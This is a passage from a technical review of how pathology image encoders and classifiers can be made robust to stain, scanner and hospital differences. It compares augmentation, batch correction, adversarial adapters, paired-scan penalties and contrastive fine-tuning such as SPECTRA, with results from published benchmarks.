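Stain augmentation averaged 86.5 over the three full datasets, second to pathology pretraining at 87.7. Ordinary training scored 82.6, and most of the more complicated methods did about equally well. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues recommend stain augmentation over stain normalization, partly because normalization adds a step to every later use of the model and can be unstable.

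Nearly all of the average gain from stain augmentation comes from the tumor data. On the other two tasks, it improved on ordinary training by about 1 point. On the tumor data, the gain was 9.7 points with all the images but only 0.1 with 3 percent of them, because ordinary training did much better on the smaller dataset. Perhaps the larger dataset let the network learn color cues that don't carry over to other cancers, and stain augmentation kept it from using them. This would fit Marty and colleagues' finding that less data can sometimes keep a network from relying on unreliable features. But the smaller dataset also had fewer test images, and the benchmark included no test of the cause.

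Pathology pretraining ranked first, but Zamanitajeddin and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the encoder's pretraining slides and the tumor data both come from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Kang and colleagues had also used RandStainNA and random grayscale in their main pretraining runs, so the encoder probably benefited from both pretraining and stain augmentation. The result therefore can't show that pretraining is better than stain augmentation.

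### Requiring the same answer for both versions

Ordinary augmentation only rewards the right answer on each altered image. One can also penalize the network for giving different answers to the original and the altered version. Miranda Ruiz, Lahrmann and colleagues (2023), in *CNN stability training improves robustness to scanner and IHC-based image variability*, minimize

loss = error on the original + w × difference between the two predictions,

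where w sets the importance of agreement. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the altered version, the divergence is 0.23, even though both predictions favor the same class.

In one study, networks learned to find the surface layer of cervical tissue on slides from one scanner, using training images altered in color, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The test sets included the same glass slides scanned on two other machines and scanned deliberately out of focus. Since the tissue was identical, differences in performance between these sets came from the scanning. The AUROC was 0.002 to 0.021 higher than with ordinary augmentation on every test set. The slides had antibody stains, so the size of the gain may be different on H&E slides.

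*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* used a similar penalty on two stain-augmented views of each H&E image. To simulate five hospitals, the researchers divided one image collection into five parts and gave each its own staining. They trained on four parts and tested on the fifth. Adding the penalty raised the average AUROC from 89.6 to 91.2 percent. Without the penalty, making the augmentation four times as strong had no effect, possibly because the four training parts already differed in their stains.

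The same researchers also trained heads on embeddings from the frozen encoder Phikon. A linear probe reached 87.9 percent, and a small neural network trained on two stain-augmented views of each image reached 92.3 percent. Training the same network with their full method reached 93.4 percent. Augmentation can therefore be useful at point (d), where only the head changes. The frozen encoder embeds several recolored copies of each training patch, and the head learns to give little weight to whatever differs between them. But part of the gain from 87.9 to 92.3 percent may come from using a more flexible head. The test also favors stain augmentation, because the simulated hospitals differ by the same kind of recoloring.

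### When the color is part of the diagnosis

Color helped to identify oral cancer in those images even though the simulated hospitals had no influence on the class. A classifier given only color statistics, with no information about shape or position, had an AUROC of 72.5 percent on parts it had not been trained on. The researchers suggest that this is why normalization did worse than light stain augmentation. The augmentation scored 89.4 percent, compared with 88.3 percent for Reinhard normalization, 86.5 percent for Macenko and 82.7 percent for Vahadane.

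Stain augmentation can also hide a useful color difference if its range is wide enough. Suppose malignant nuclei contain 0.6 units of hematoxylin on average and benign ones 0.5. If α varies by 5 percent, the malignant nuclei range from 0.57 to 0.63 and the benign ones from about 0.48 to 0.53, so the amount still separates them. If α varies by 20 percent, the ranges are 0.48 to 0.72 and 0.40 to 0.60, and they overlap. A range wide enough to hide a stain difference between two hospitals will also hide an equally large diagnostic difference between patches.

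Stain augmentation preserves differences within a patch much better, because it applies the same α and β to every pixel. A malignant nucleus with 20 percent more hematoxylin than the benign nucleus beside it still has 20 percent more after any change of α. The augmentation therefore encourages a network to compare nuclei with their surroundings, as a pathologist might when a slide is unusually dark. It does the most harm when the diagnosis depends on the overall amount of stain. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* gives antibody stain scoring as an obvious case where one should not train for stain invariance at all.

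### Variation that the training did not include

A network can learn to ignore only the kinds of variation that appear in its training images. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) describes stain augmentation as randomizing the average stain level of each image and keeping all other information as predictive features. That other information includes scanner sharpness, compression and magnification.

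The oral cancer researchers also tested their networks on 150 patients from other institutions. The AUROC was 94 to 95 percent on held-out images from the training sources, but on the new patients it fell to 58.0 percent with light stain augmentation and to 50.2 percent with the full method, which is no better than guessing. The new images had a higher magnification, so cells appeared about twice as large as in the most magnified training images. The researchers consider this the main cause of the drop, though the patients and tissue preparation also differed.

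Such variation is often easier to handle in training than at inference, because detail lost to blur, compression or low resolution can't be fully restored, but a training program can degrade good images in the same ways. A network trained on both versions can learn to use features that survive the damage. Miranda Ruiz and colleagues and Tomar and colleagues both used blur in this way.

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023) took augmentation to an extreme with *SynthSeg*, a network that outlines the structures in a brain scan. They trained it only on artificial images, made from maps that assign each point in a brain to a structure, such as gray or white matter. For every image, the training program distorts a map, gives each structure a random brightness, and blurs the result to a random resolution. White matter may be brighter than gray matter in one image and darker in the next, so the network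 has to rely on shape and position. Without retraining, it worked on real MRI scans with many different contrasts and resolutions, and even on CT scans.

This would be hard to copy in pathology. An equivalent program would need maps of every nucleus, gland and fiber in a tissue sample, including the fine texture inside the nuclei that pathologists use to recognize cancer. It would also work only for diagnoses that do not depend on how strongly the tissue takes up each stain.

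## Correcting a pretrained encoder without pretraining it again

A laboratory that downloads an encoder can't change the augmentation its developers used in pretraining. It can still correct the embeddings, train the head differently, or train the encoder a little further. These are points (d) and (e) in the list of places to intervene. The table lists the main options from the lightest to the heaviest:

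| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | Head | Diagnoses, hospital labels, and slides of every combination of the two |
| Batch correction | Embeddings | Hospital labels, and a set of typical slides from each new hospital |
| Adversarial adapter | Extra layers after the encoder | Diagnoses and hospital labels |
| Robustness losses | Head | Diagnoses, and slides scanned on two machines |
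| Adapters trained on matched images | Encoder | The same tissue under several stains and scanners |
| Adapters trained with strong augmentation | Encoder | Unlabeled slides |

### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that retraining only the last layer of a network can be enough to overcome a shortcut. They started with networks trained on photographs in which most birds appeared against their usual background, such as waterbirds against water. They then retrained the last layer on a small set of photographs with equal numbers of every combination of bird and background. The retrained networks did about as well on the rare combinations as networks trained with more elaborate methods. The earlier layers had already learned to recognize the birds, but the old last layer had given the background too much weight.

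In the 0.83/0.17 training set of Kömen and colleagues, each common combination of hospital and diagnosis has 12,500 patches and each rare one has 2,500. Keeping 2,500 patches of each combination would balance the set but discard two thirds of the data. Counting each rare patch five times would balance it without discarding any. Either way, hospital and diagnosis would no longer be correlated. In another of their training sets, each hospital has only one diagnosis, so two of the four combinations are missing. Reweighting can't balance that set, and the laboratory would need new slides of the missing combinations.

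Training a head on balanced data teaches it to ignore the differences between the hospitals in its training set, but a new hospital may differ from them in a way the head wasn't trained to ignore. Retraining the last layer also can't add a feature the encoder doesn't represent, as with Alavi's network trained from scratch on cats and dogs.

### Subtracting the hospital from the embeddings

Batch correction gives every hospital's embeddings the same mean and standard deviation. It applies the formula for Reinhard normalization to each number in the embedding instead of each color channel, and the reference values come from all the hospitals pooled together. ComBat, a version from genetics, also makes the estimates more stable for hospitals with few images. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* calls it a promising way to combine slides from different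 sources, but stresses that the resulting models need testing on outside data.

The correction works perfectly if a scanner shifts every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. Filiot and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they scanned the same 225 patches of colorectal cancer on seven scanners and plotted their H-Optimus-0 embeddings in two dimensions. The seven clouds of points had similar shapes and seemed to differ mostly in position.

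They nevertheless argue that such corrections can only partly remove the shift. Their evidence comes from 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. The task was to match a patch from one scanner to the same patch from the others, among near-identical neighbors. Average precision, which is 1 if the right matches always rank first, was about 0.91 for the original H-Optimus-0 and 0.99 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned encoder also reached any given score about eight layers earlier, which shows that fine-tuning changes the encoder well before its last layer. But the comparison did not include the original embeddings after batch correction, so it doesn't show whether a correction after the last layer would fail.

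A clearer weakness is that batch correction can remove part of the diagnosis along with the hospital. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancerous patches and 0 for normal ones. If 80 percent of hospital A's patches are cancerous and 20 percent of hospital B's, the hospital averages are 0.8 and 0.2. Subtracting them gives these values:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancerous | 0.2 | 0.8 |
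| Normal | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The smallest gap between a cancerous patch and a normal one has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, so noise will cause more errors. If A had only cancerous patches and B only normal ones, every value would become 0. The same thing can happen at a new hospital if the laboratory estimates the average from a few slides that all contain cancer, because the correction then subtracts the effect of the cancer too.

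PathoROB's developers tested several corrections that leave the encoder unchanged, including batch correction. According to BIFOLD, these substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate it. In one error they describe, a classification head confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

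The diagnosis can also guide the correction. In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) trained a new map of the embeddings from eight frozen encoders, using labels to bring patches of the same tissue type together. The robustness index rose for all eight encoders, a classifier became worse at identifying the hospital, and average accuracy for tissue type exceeded 96 percent on public datasets. Part of the rise in the index is expected, because the index is higher when neighbors share a class, and the training moves patches of the same class closer together. If hospital and tissue type were correlated in the training data, the map could also learn to use the hospital.

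### Training an adapter to hide the hospital

An adversarial adapter learns what to remove from the embeddings, so nobody has to specify it. The adapter is a small network that converts each embedding from the frozen encoder into a new one. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from the new embedding, and another predicts the hospital. Training adjusts the hospital classifier to make fewer errors, but it adjusts the adapter to reduce the diagnosis classifier's errors and increase the hospital classifier's. To do this, the program reverses the sign of the hospital classifier's training signal before passing it back to the adapter, which pushes the adapter toward embeddings that make the hospital harder to predict.

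Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, trained such adapters to distinguish two types of breast cancer. The data came from 80 slides, 20 from each of four hospitals, all from White women aged 60 to 79. Here are the accuracies for five of the encoders:

| Encoder | Hospital, original | Hospital, adapted | Diagnosis, original | Diagnosis, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
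| UNI2-h | 79% | 19% | 92% | 92% |
| Virchow | 71% | 18% | 91% | 91% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 81% | 34% | 91% | 92% |
| Phikon | 85% | 45% | 85% | 88% |
| Phikon-v2 | 92% | 48% | 87% | 86% |

With four hospitals of equal size, guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The adapters therefore seem to hide the hospital almost completely for some encoders, with little effect on the diagnosis.

These hospital accuracies may overstate how much hospital information the adapter removed. Zhang does not describe training a new hospital classifier on the finished embeddings, so the figures probably come from the classifier that the adapter was trained against. For the encoder MUSK, that classifier's AUC was 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.00 over five repetitions. A classifier that gives every patch the same answer would produce this result, even if the embeddings still contained information about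 the hospital. A convincing test would freeze the adapted embeddings and train a new hospital classifier on them.

The data also made it easy to preserve diagnostic accuracy. Zhang kept only patches for which another model, CONCH, had predicted the slide's diagnosis with a confidence above 0.8. This left about 4,000 clear examples, so any loss of accuracy on difficult patches would not have shown up. All four hospitals appeared in both training and testing. A later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that the method maintains or improves diagnostic accuracy and is particularly effective outside the training domain.

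Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI*, warn that adversarial penalties can do harm. They trained whole networks to recognize a type of damage in glomeruli, the kidney's filters, using 9,674 patches from three centers. The patches had four kinds of stain, H&E and three others, so the color differences were much larger than those between two laboratories' H&E slides. Each network had one head for the damage and one for the stain, and minimized

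loss = damage error + μ × stain error.

Training rewards the network for recognizing the stain when μ is positive and for getting it wrong when μ is negative. Changing μ did not significantly affect accuracy for the damage, so the networks had probably not used the stain as a shortcut. But with a strongly negative μ, their uncertainty about the damage rose from about 0.06 to 0.5.

This penalty differs from Zhang's, which always trains the hospital classifier to predict correctly. A negative μ trains the stain head to be wrong, and its error has no upper limit. If the head gives each of the four stains a probability of 0.25, its error is ln 4, or 1.39. Lowering the probability of the right stain to 0.01 raises the error to 4.61, and lowering it to 0.0001 raises it to 9.21. The network can keep improving its total loss this way without getting any better at the damage task. It also has to detect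 the stain to give the right answer a low probability, which is why the stain head scored below chance. The result is a good reason to avoid this loss, but only weak evidence against adversarial adapters.

Daouk and colleagues recommend rewarding the stain head for uncertainty instead. This reward has a limit, because uncertainty is highest when the head gives all four stains equal probability. With this reward, the stain head stayed at chance and uncertainty about the damage stayed near 0.06. Their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that this removes the stain information, because the stain head can produce equal probabilities by ignoring its input features, whatever they contain. It also scored at chance when μ was 0, because it was untrained. As with Zhang's adapters, a new classifier trained on the features would show whether they still contain the information.

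### Penalizing a head for disagreeing with itself

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, avoid predicting the hospital or scanner altogether. They scan each training slide on two machines and penalize the head for treating the two images differently. Their loss has three parts:

loss = error in predicting the outcome + w × (patch penalty + score penalty).

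The patch penalty is low when the head's internal representations of the same patch on two scanners are more alike than those of patches from different patients. The score penalty is the squared difference between the head's final predictions for the two scans of a slide. Henriksen and colleagues include it because later layers could amplify any small difference left between the patch representations if that helped the head take a shortcut. The encoder stays frozen, and once trained, the head needs only one scan of each slide.

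They tested this on eight encoders with 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. One task was to predict how patients with bowel cancer would fare. They trained the heads on four groups of patients and tested them on about 3,000 others from a clinical trial. Most of the trial patients had one tissue section scanned on five machines in Norway, and some also had a section that a British laboratory had prepared and scanned.

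Without the penalties, the scores for one patient could vary greatly from image to image. A relative measure of this variation was about 0.25 for six of the encoders, 0.45 for Phikon-v2 and 0.52 for Hibou-L. With the penalties, it fell below 0.1 for those six encoders and below 0.2 for the other two. Some of this drop may have occurred because the penalties also made the scores less extreme, but the final classifications also became more consistent. For the six better encoders, two images of the same patient received the same classification 90 to 93 percent of the time without the penalties and more than 95 percent with them. The scores ranked patients by risk about as well as before, or better.

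Accuracy improved more on another task, predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Every encoder improved significantly. With Virchow2, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement between images of the same patient rose from 83 to 97 percent.

Training on only two scanners may have been enough because each scanner affects encoders' embeddings in much the same way across datasets. Henriksen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify five scanners from one trial's embeddings, and it was 98.6 to 100 percent accurate on the other trial's. If a scanner's effects lie in the same directions in every dataset, a head that learns to ignore them on one group of patients can also ignore them on another.

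The penalties reduce accuracy if w is too large. A head that gives every slide the same score would satisfy the score penalty perfectly but predict nothing. Henriksen and colleagues found that accuracy rose with w and then fell, and that the best value ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and the task. A laboratory therefore needs a separate set of labeled slides to choose w. It also needs paired scans, which Henriksen and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical and expensive.

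Rescanning a slide changes the scanner but not the stain or section thickness, so training on the pairs can't directly make a head ignore differences in stain or thickness. The improved agreement with the British sections suggests that some of the benefit carries over. Each training slide appears with the same outcome under both scanners, so the scanner can't predict the outcome in training. The hospital still could, but the experiment did not test a training set in which the hospital predicts the outcome.

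### Matching the same tissue across stains and scanners

All the methods so far leave the encoder unchanged, so each new head needs its own correction or has to train on corrected embeddings. Fine-tuning the encoder builds in the correction, so it only has to be made once. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes one such method, SPECTRA.

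SPECTRA trains on PLISM, the collection that Schoenpflug and colleagues used to choose realistic stains. PLISM contains 46 types of human tissue, stained under 13 H&E protocols and scanned on seven machines, which makes 91 slide images. Owkin aligned the images and cut each into 16,278 patches at the same positions, so every position has 91 matching patches. Patches that differ only in scanner show exactly the same tissue, because they come from the same glass slide. Patches with different stains come from neighboring sections, which have the same structure but not exactly the same cells.

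SPECTRA's developers set aside two scanners and three stains for testing. The other five scanners and ten stains give 50 training conditions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose two conditions and 900 positions at random, and embed the resulting 1,800 patches.
2. Take each patch in turn and compare it with all 900 patches from the other condition.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the patch from the same position becomes more similar and the other 899 become less similar.

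For a patch at position i, the loss is

L_i = −ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j w_ij exp(s_ij / τ) ].

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the patch at position i and the candidate at position j, and the sum covers all 900 candidates. The temperature τ is 0.07, which amplifies small differences in similarity. The weights w_ij are 1 for most candidates and differ only for those that probably show the same tissue type. In tests, these weights did little to improve the robustness index.

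Suppose there are three candidates, all with a weight of 1. The correct one has a similarity of 0.9, and the others have 0.8 and 0.5. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. If the closer wrong candidate also had a similarity of 0.9, the fraction would fall to 0.50 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The loss therefore falls most when the encoder separates the correct patch from the closest wrong candidates, which requires recording fine details of the tissue.

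All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognizing either doesn't help the encoder find the correct match. The loss doesn't directly penalize encoding them, since adding the same scanner component to all 900 candidates would change their similarities to the query by the same amount and leave the loss unchanged. But training discourages this indirectly, because the loss compares vectors scaled to a fixed length, and a scanner component leaves less of that length for the details that distinguish one piece of tissue from another.

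The developers discard a few extra layers after training, as in SimCLR, so the embedding could keep more information about the scanner than the loss suggests.

SPECTRA changes the encoder through low-rank adapters. For each large table of weights W in the encoder, it keeps W fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 1,024 columns. Together they contain about 164,000 weights, or 3.9 percent as many as W. Across the seven encoders, the adapters amounted to 2.7 to 4.4 percent of each encoder's weights. After training, the developers add BA to W permanently, so the corrected encoder is no larger or slower than the original. A laboratory still has to retrain its heads, because the embeddings have changed.

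### What SPECTRA gained

The robustness index rose for all seven encoders. The table also reports a search test, in which the encoder had to find a patch's counterpart from another scanner or stain among 256 candidates. Guessing would succeed 0.4 percent of the time.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Found across scanners | Found across stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 85.8% → 99.5% | 69.6% → 89.7% |
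| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 86.8% → 99.5% | 68.2% → 91.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 93.9% → 99.7% | 76.1% → 91.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75.2% → 99.1% | 56.0% → 88.3% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 97.8% → 99.5% | 83.0% → 91.5% |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 75.8% → 99.7% | 59.7% → 93.1% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85.4% → 99.1% | 69.6% → 90.3% |

Every image in the search test came from a condition with at least one scanner or stain absent from training. But the pieces of tissue were the same as in training, so the test shows that the correction extends to new scanners and stains but provides little evidence about new tissue.

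The robustness index covers new tissue and new hospitals, but the developers also used it to select the encoders. They measured it on PathoROB every 50 training steps to decide when to stop and which version to keep. Some of the rise could therefore come from picking a version that happened to suit PathoROB. This bias is probably small compared with the gains, because each run offered only a few versions to choose from and three separate runs for each encoder ended within 0.014 of one another. Selecting versions this way also makes SPECTRA less free of labels than it seems, because computing the index requires each patch's diagnosis and hospital.

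PathoROB did not influence the other benchmarks in this way, and scores on them mostly improved too. Every encoder's average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations, rose by 0.009 to 0.038. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose slightly on average, by 0.002 to 0.017.

The fine-tuning was also short. The developers kept versions from steps 100 to 200, by which time the encoder had processed at most 360,000 patches, less than half of the training patches in PLISM.

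The index measures only an embedding's nearest neighbors, and fine-tuning could affect these more than it affects linear heads, as stain normalization did. Given the results of Grisi and colleagues, an encoder with a higher index is still likely to lead to fewer shortcut errors. Training heads on tied data before and after fine-tuning would test this directly.

### What it cost

On PathoROB's patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, fine-tuning made every encoder's embeddings slightly worse at grouping tissue by diagnosis. The share of a patch's nearest neighbors with the same diagnosis fell by 0.010 to 0.030. With 61 neighbors, a fall of 0.030 means about two fewer with the same diagnosis. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbor vote, averaged over PathoROB's three datasets, hardly changed (−0.005 to +0.003).

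The drop was larger on a benchmark for classifying patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas into 32 cancer types. Accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The SPECTRA paper leaves open whether the encoders lost a shortcut or useful biology. A lost shortcut is plausible because institution and cancer type are confounded in this collection.

That explanation fits less well with the fall in matching neighbors on PathoROB, whose patches are balanced between classes and hospitals. The hospital gives no information about the class there, so removing hospital information should do no harm. SPECTRA probably removed some useful information too, perhaps because it treats neighboring sections as identical even though their cells differ. Testing the 32 cancer types on slides from other institutions would help show how much of the 5 points came from a shortcut.

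Calibration also worsened for some encoders. A head is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy widened for four of the seven encoders, and for Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h the change exceeded the variation between runs. For these three, the gap grew by about half a point to one point, from initial values between 2.9 and 4.0 points. The worst case was a breast cancer dataset with 132 test images, where UNI2-h's gap grew from 8.4 to 23.4 points. A laboratory that relies on a head's confidence should therefore recheck its calibration after switching to the fine-tuned encoder.

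PLISM comes from one institution and has only 46 small pieces of tissue on each slide. The SPECTRA paper did not test whether another matched collection would work better.

### Other ways to change the weights

Filiot and colleagues obtained similar results with ten encoders. The robustness index rose for every encoder, and the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Five of the ten are also in the SPECTRA table, and their final values in the two studies differ by at most 0.03. UNI2-h, for instance, reached 0.908 with one method and 0.907 with the other. The agreement between two groups on how much fine-tuning can achieve makes it less likely that either result depends on a lucky choice of version.

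The index captures little of how an embedding is organized as a whole, so Filiot and colleagues also clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon patches by similarity. They scored how well the clusters matched the five hospitals and the diagnosis, with about 0 for random agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the clusters scored 0.46 for the hospital and 0.00 for the diagnosis. Afterward they scored 0.01 and 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. The older encoder Phikon improved much less on Camelyon, where its index rose from 0.011 to 0.244.

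Performance on other tasks improved on average. Filiot and colleagues report a 43 percent gain across three benchmarks, but that figure is based on rankings. The scores themselves rose modestly, from 0.398 to 0.411 for predicting gene activity and from 54.9 to 56.6 for slide-level tasks. They say they observed no trade-off, though a few encoders did slightly worse on one benchmark.

Others can't repeat this work, because the paper does not describe the training data, the loss or which weights changed. Filiot and colleagues released fine-tuned versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, so laboratories can test those two encoders but can't apply the method to others. SPECTRA's code is public.

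Matched images may not be necessary. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) continued the self-supervised training of Phikon and Virchow2 by training adapters on ordinary lung cancer slides. They used strong augmentation, varying the hue over its full range and changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adding augmentation to the pretraining itself. The method doesn't require labels, rescanning or access to the original pretraining data.

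To measure the effect, Bøe and colleagues took slides of one type of lung cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a Norwegian hospital and a German one. They sorted the patches into 200 clusters and calculated the share of each cluster that came from its most common source. For Phikon, the average share fell from 98.6 percent to between 56.7 and 59.6 percent, depending on which of the three sources supplied the training slides. For Virchow2, it fell from 63.2 percent to between 50.1 and 57.3 percent.

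Bøe and colleagues give one third as the ideal value, but their sources differ in size. The Cancer Genome Atlas supplied 498 of the 1,020 slides, and they took 100 patches from each slide, so even perfectly mixed clusters would score about 49 percent. The best Virchow2 result, 50.1 percent, is therefore almost complete mixing.

Mixing alone doesn't make an encoder useful, since one that placed patches at random would also score about 49 percent. Bøe and colleagues looked at sample patches and found that the new clusters seemed to follow tissue type more and color less. They conclude that the adapted encoders may produce more robust features. SPECTRA and the method of Filiot and colleagues have stronger support, because their encoders also did well on many diagnostic tasks.

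These fine-tuning experiments provide the controlled comparison that Ebbert and Della Corte lacked. Each encoder has the same architecture and pretraining before and after fine-tuning, so the change in its embeddings must come from the additional training. Training a small set of added weights can therefore greatly reduce a nuisance feature learned in pretraining, without repeating the pretraining.

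## The sources and balance of the training data

Ebbert and Della Corte's suggestion that robust encoders owe their results partly to diverse data sources leaves open what "diverse" means. It can refer to the number of slides, to the number of hospitals and scanners that produced them, or to whether the diagnosis is independent of the hospital. A training set can have one of these properties without the others, as in these three imaginary collections:

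| Slides | Hospitals | Share of slides with cancer | What a head trained on them can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | Half | No hospital shortcut, but only one laboratory's stain |
| 10,000 | 100 | All at 50 hospitals, none at the other 50 | Many stains, but each one reveals the diagnosis |
| 2,000 | 2 | Half at each | No hospital shortcut, but only two stains |

The Cancer Genome Atlas resembles the collection with 100 hospitals. It covers many stains and scanners, since its breast cancer slides alone come from more than 40 sites (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026, *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*). But its source codes indicate the cancer type as well as the institution, so adding more sites under the same system would add stains without removing the link between source code and cancer type.

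The institution is a weaker clue to the cancer type than the code, because some institutions supplied several cancers under different codes. De Jong and colleagues used such institutions to build a more balanced set. They chose five cancer types and five institutions that had each supplied more than one of them, and took 10 slides for each combination. Only 20 of the 25 combinations existed, so the set contained 200 slides from a collection of many thousands.

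These properties affect the encoder and the head differently. Self-supervised pretraining uses no diagnoses, so a link between hospital and diagnosis doesn't directly reward the encoder for recording the hospital. But adding hospitals can increase the reward for recording them. In the earlier example of matching views, identifying the hospital out of eight supplied 3 of the 10 bits the encoder needed. It would supply none with one hospital and 6 with 64. Adding hospitals therefore doesn't make an encoder stop recording hospital differences unless augmentation hides them. It may still help, because an encoder pretrained on one laboratory's stain could respond unpredictably to others.

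### Rankings of released encoders

PathoROB ranks 20 encoders using about 100,000 patches from 34 centers. BIFOLD reports that none of the encoders was fully robust and that the hospital could be identified from their embeddings with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. Larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that combine images and text. Ebbert and Della Corte quote encoder scores of 0.463 to 0.877 from the 2025 version of the study, and a correlation of 0.692 between the scores and the size of the training data.

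Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) give a similar comparison in *HERO*, a report from the company Caris Life Sciences on its encoder of that name:

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.861 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1 million | 0.814 |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 |
| UNI2-h | 350,000 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 |
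| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 |

Without HERO, the encoders rank in the same order by size as by robustness. HERO has the highest robustness index but was trained on less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2. Its slides all came from one laboratory, though that laboratory used three kinds of scanner.

Several choices could explain this. Li and colleagues sorted 1.1 billion patches into 10,000 clusters by appearance and capped the number taken from each, which left 500 million. Without the cap, common tissue from large specimens would dominate the data. For example, slides of the female genital tract made up 7 percent of the collection but 27 percent of the patches. The cap balances the kinds of tissue but does not directly address the link between hospital and diagnosis. They also varied the stains at random and added a final training stage meant to preserve local detail. That stage raised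 the index from 0.881 to 0.892, so HERO was already ahead of Virchow2 without it. Li and colleagues did not test the balancing or the choice of slides separately.

De Jong and colleagues used the original robustness index, which can exceed 1, to compare three pairs of older and newer encoders, each pair from the same developers. UNI2-h scored higher than UNI (0.93 versus 0.88) and Virchow2 higher than Virchow (1.2 versus 0.93), but Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon (0.74 versus 0.84). All three newer encoders had more training data, but Virchow2's developers also modified the training method and used four magnifications instead of one.

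### Why the correlation cannot isolate size

Suppose stain augmentation raises an encoder's index from 0.6 to 0.8 and the number of slides has no effect. If developers with a million slides usually use stain augmentation and those with 50,000 usually don't, the index will still correlate strongly with the number of slides. The same could happen with the number of hospitals, the number of weights in the encoder or the training objective, since all of these have tended to change as collections grew. To separate their effects, someone would have to pretrain several encoders in the same way on different collections, for instance 100,000 slides from one hospital, 100,000 from 50 hospitals, and a million from that same single hospital.

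Without that experiment, exceptions to the trend are informative. Grisi and colleagues (July 2026) provide several, using a measure that scores every patch, unlike the robustness index. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same class from other centers, at an average distance d_SO, and the five nearest with another class from the same center, at an average distance d_OS. The patch's margin is

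(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when patches with the same biology are closer and negative when patches from the same center are closer.

Grisi and colleagues ranked 20 pathology encoders by their median margin on three datasets, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Robustness therefore seems to depend largely on the encoder, though the dataset matters too, since Virchow2 came first on Camelyon but fifth and seventh on the other two. Every encoder had some patches with negative margins. On Camelyon, the share of patches without a positive margin ranged from 9 percent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 percent for Hibou-L.

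Several of the Camelyon results are hard to explain by the amount of data:

- CONCH had the same median margin as Virchow2, 0.20. Its developers used about 20,000 slides and then 1.2 million pairs of images and captions, compared with Virchow2's 3.1 million slides.
- H0-mini, a small encoder trained to imitate H-Optimus-0, had a margin of 0.17, while H-Optimus-0 itself had 0.05.
- Midnight-12k and Phikon both learned only from The Cancer Genome Atlas, but their margins were 0.11 and −0.20. The source of the slides is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.
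- DINOv2-B, which learned from ordinary photographs, had a margin of 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders.

DINOv2-B may have a positive margin only because it records less of everything that distinguishes one slide from another. A nearest-neighbor vote on its embeddings was less accurate than one on any pathology encoder's embeddings, at recognizing both tumors and the center. Still, pretraining on tens or hundreds of thousands of slides evidently can make an encoder more sensitive to the center than one never trained on tissue.

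### When only the scanner differs

To isolate the effect of the scanner, Thiringer and colleagues scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines and compared 14 encoders, including one trained on ordinary photographs. Because every machine scanned the same slides, differences in patients or staining can't explain the results. Most of the encoders' outputs strongly reflected which scanner was used, and no encoder was reliably robust to the change of scanner. The amount of training data, the size of the model and how recent it was did not predict robustness in any simple way.

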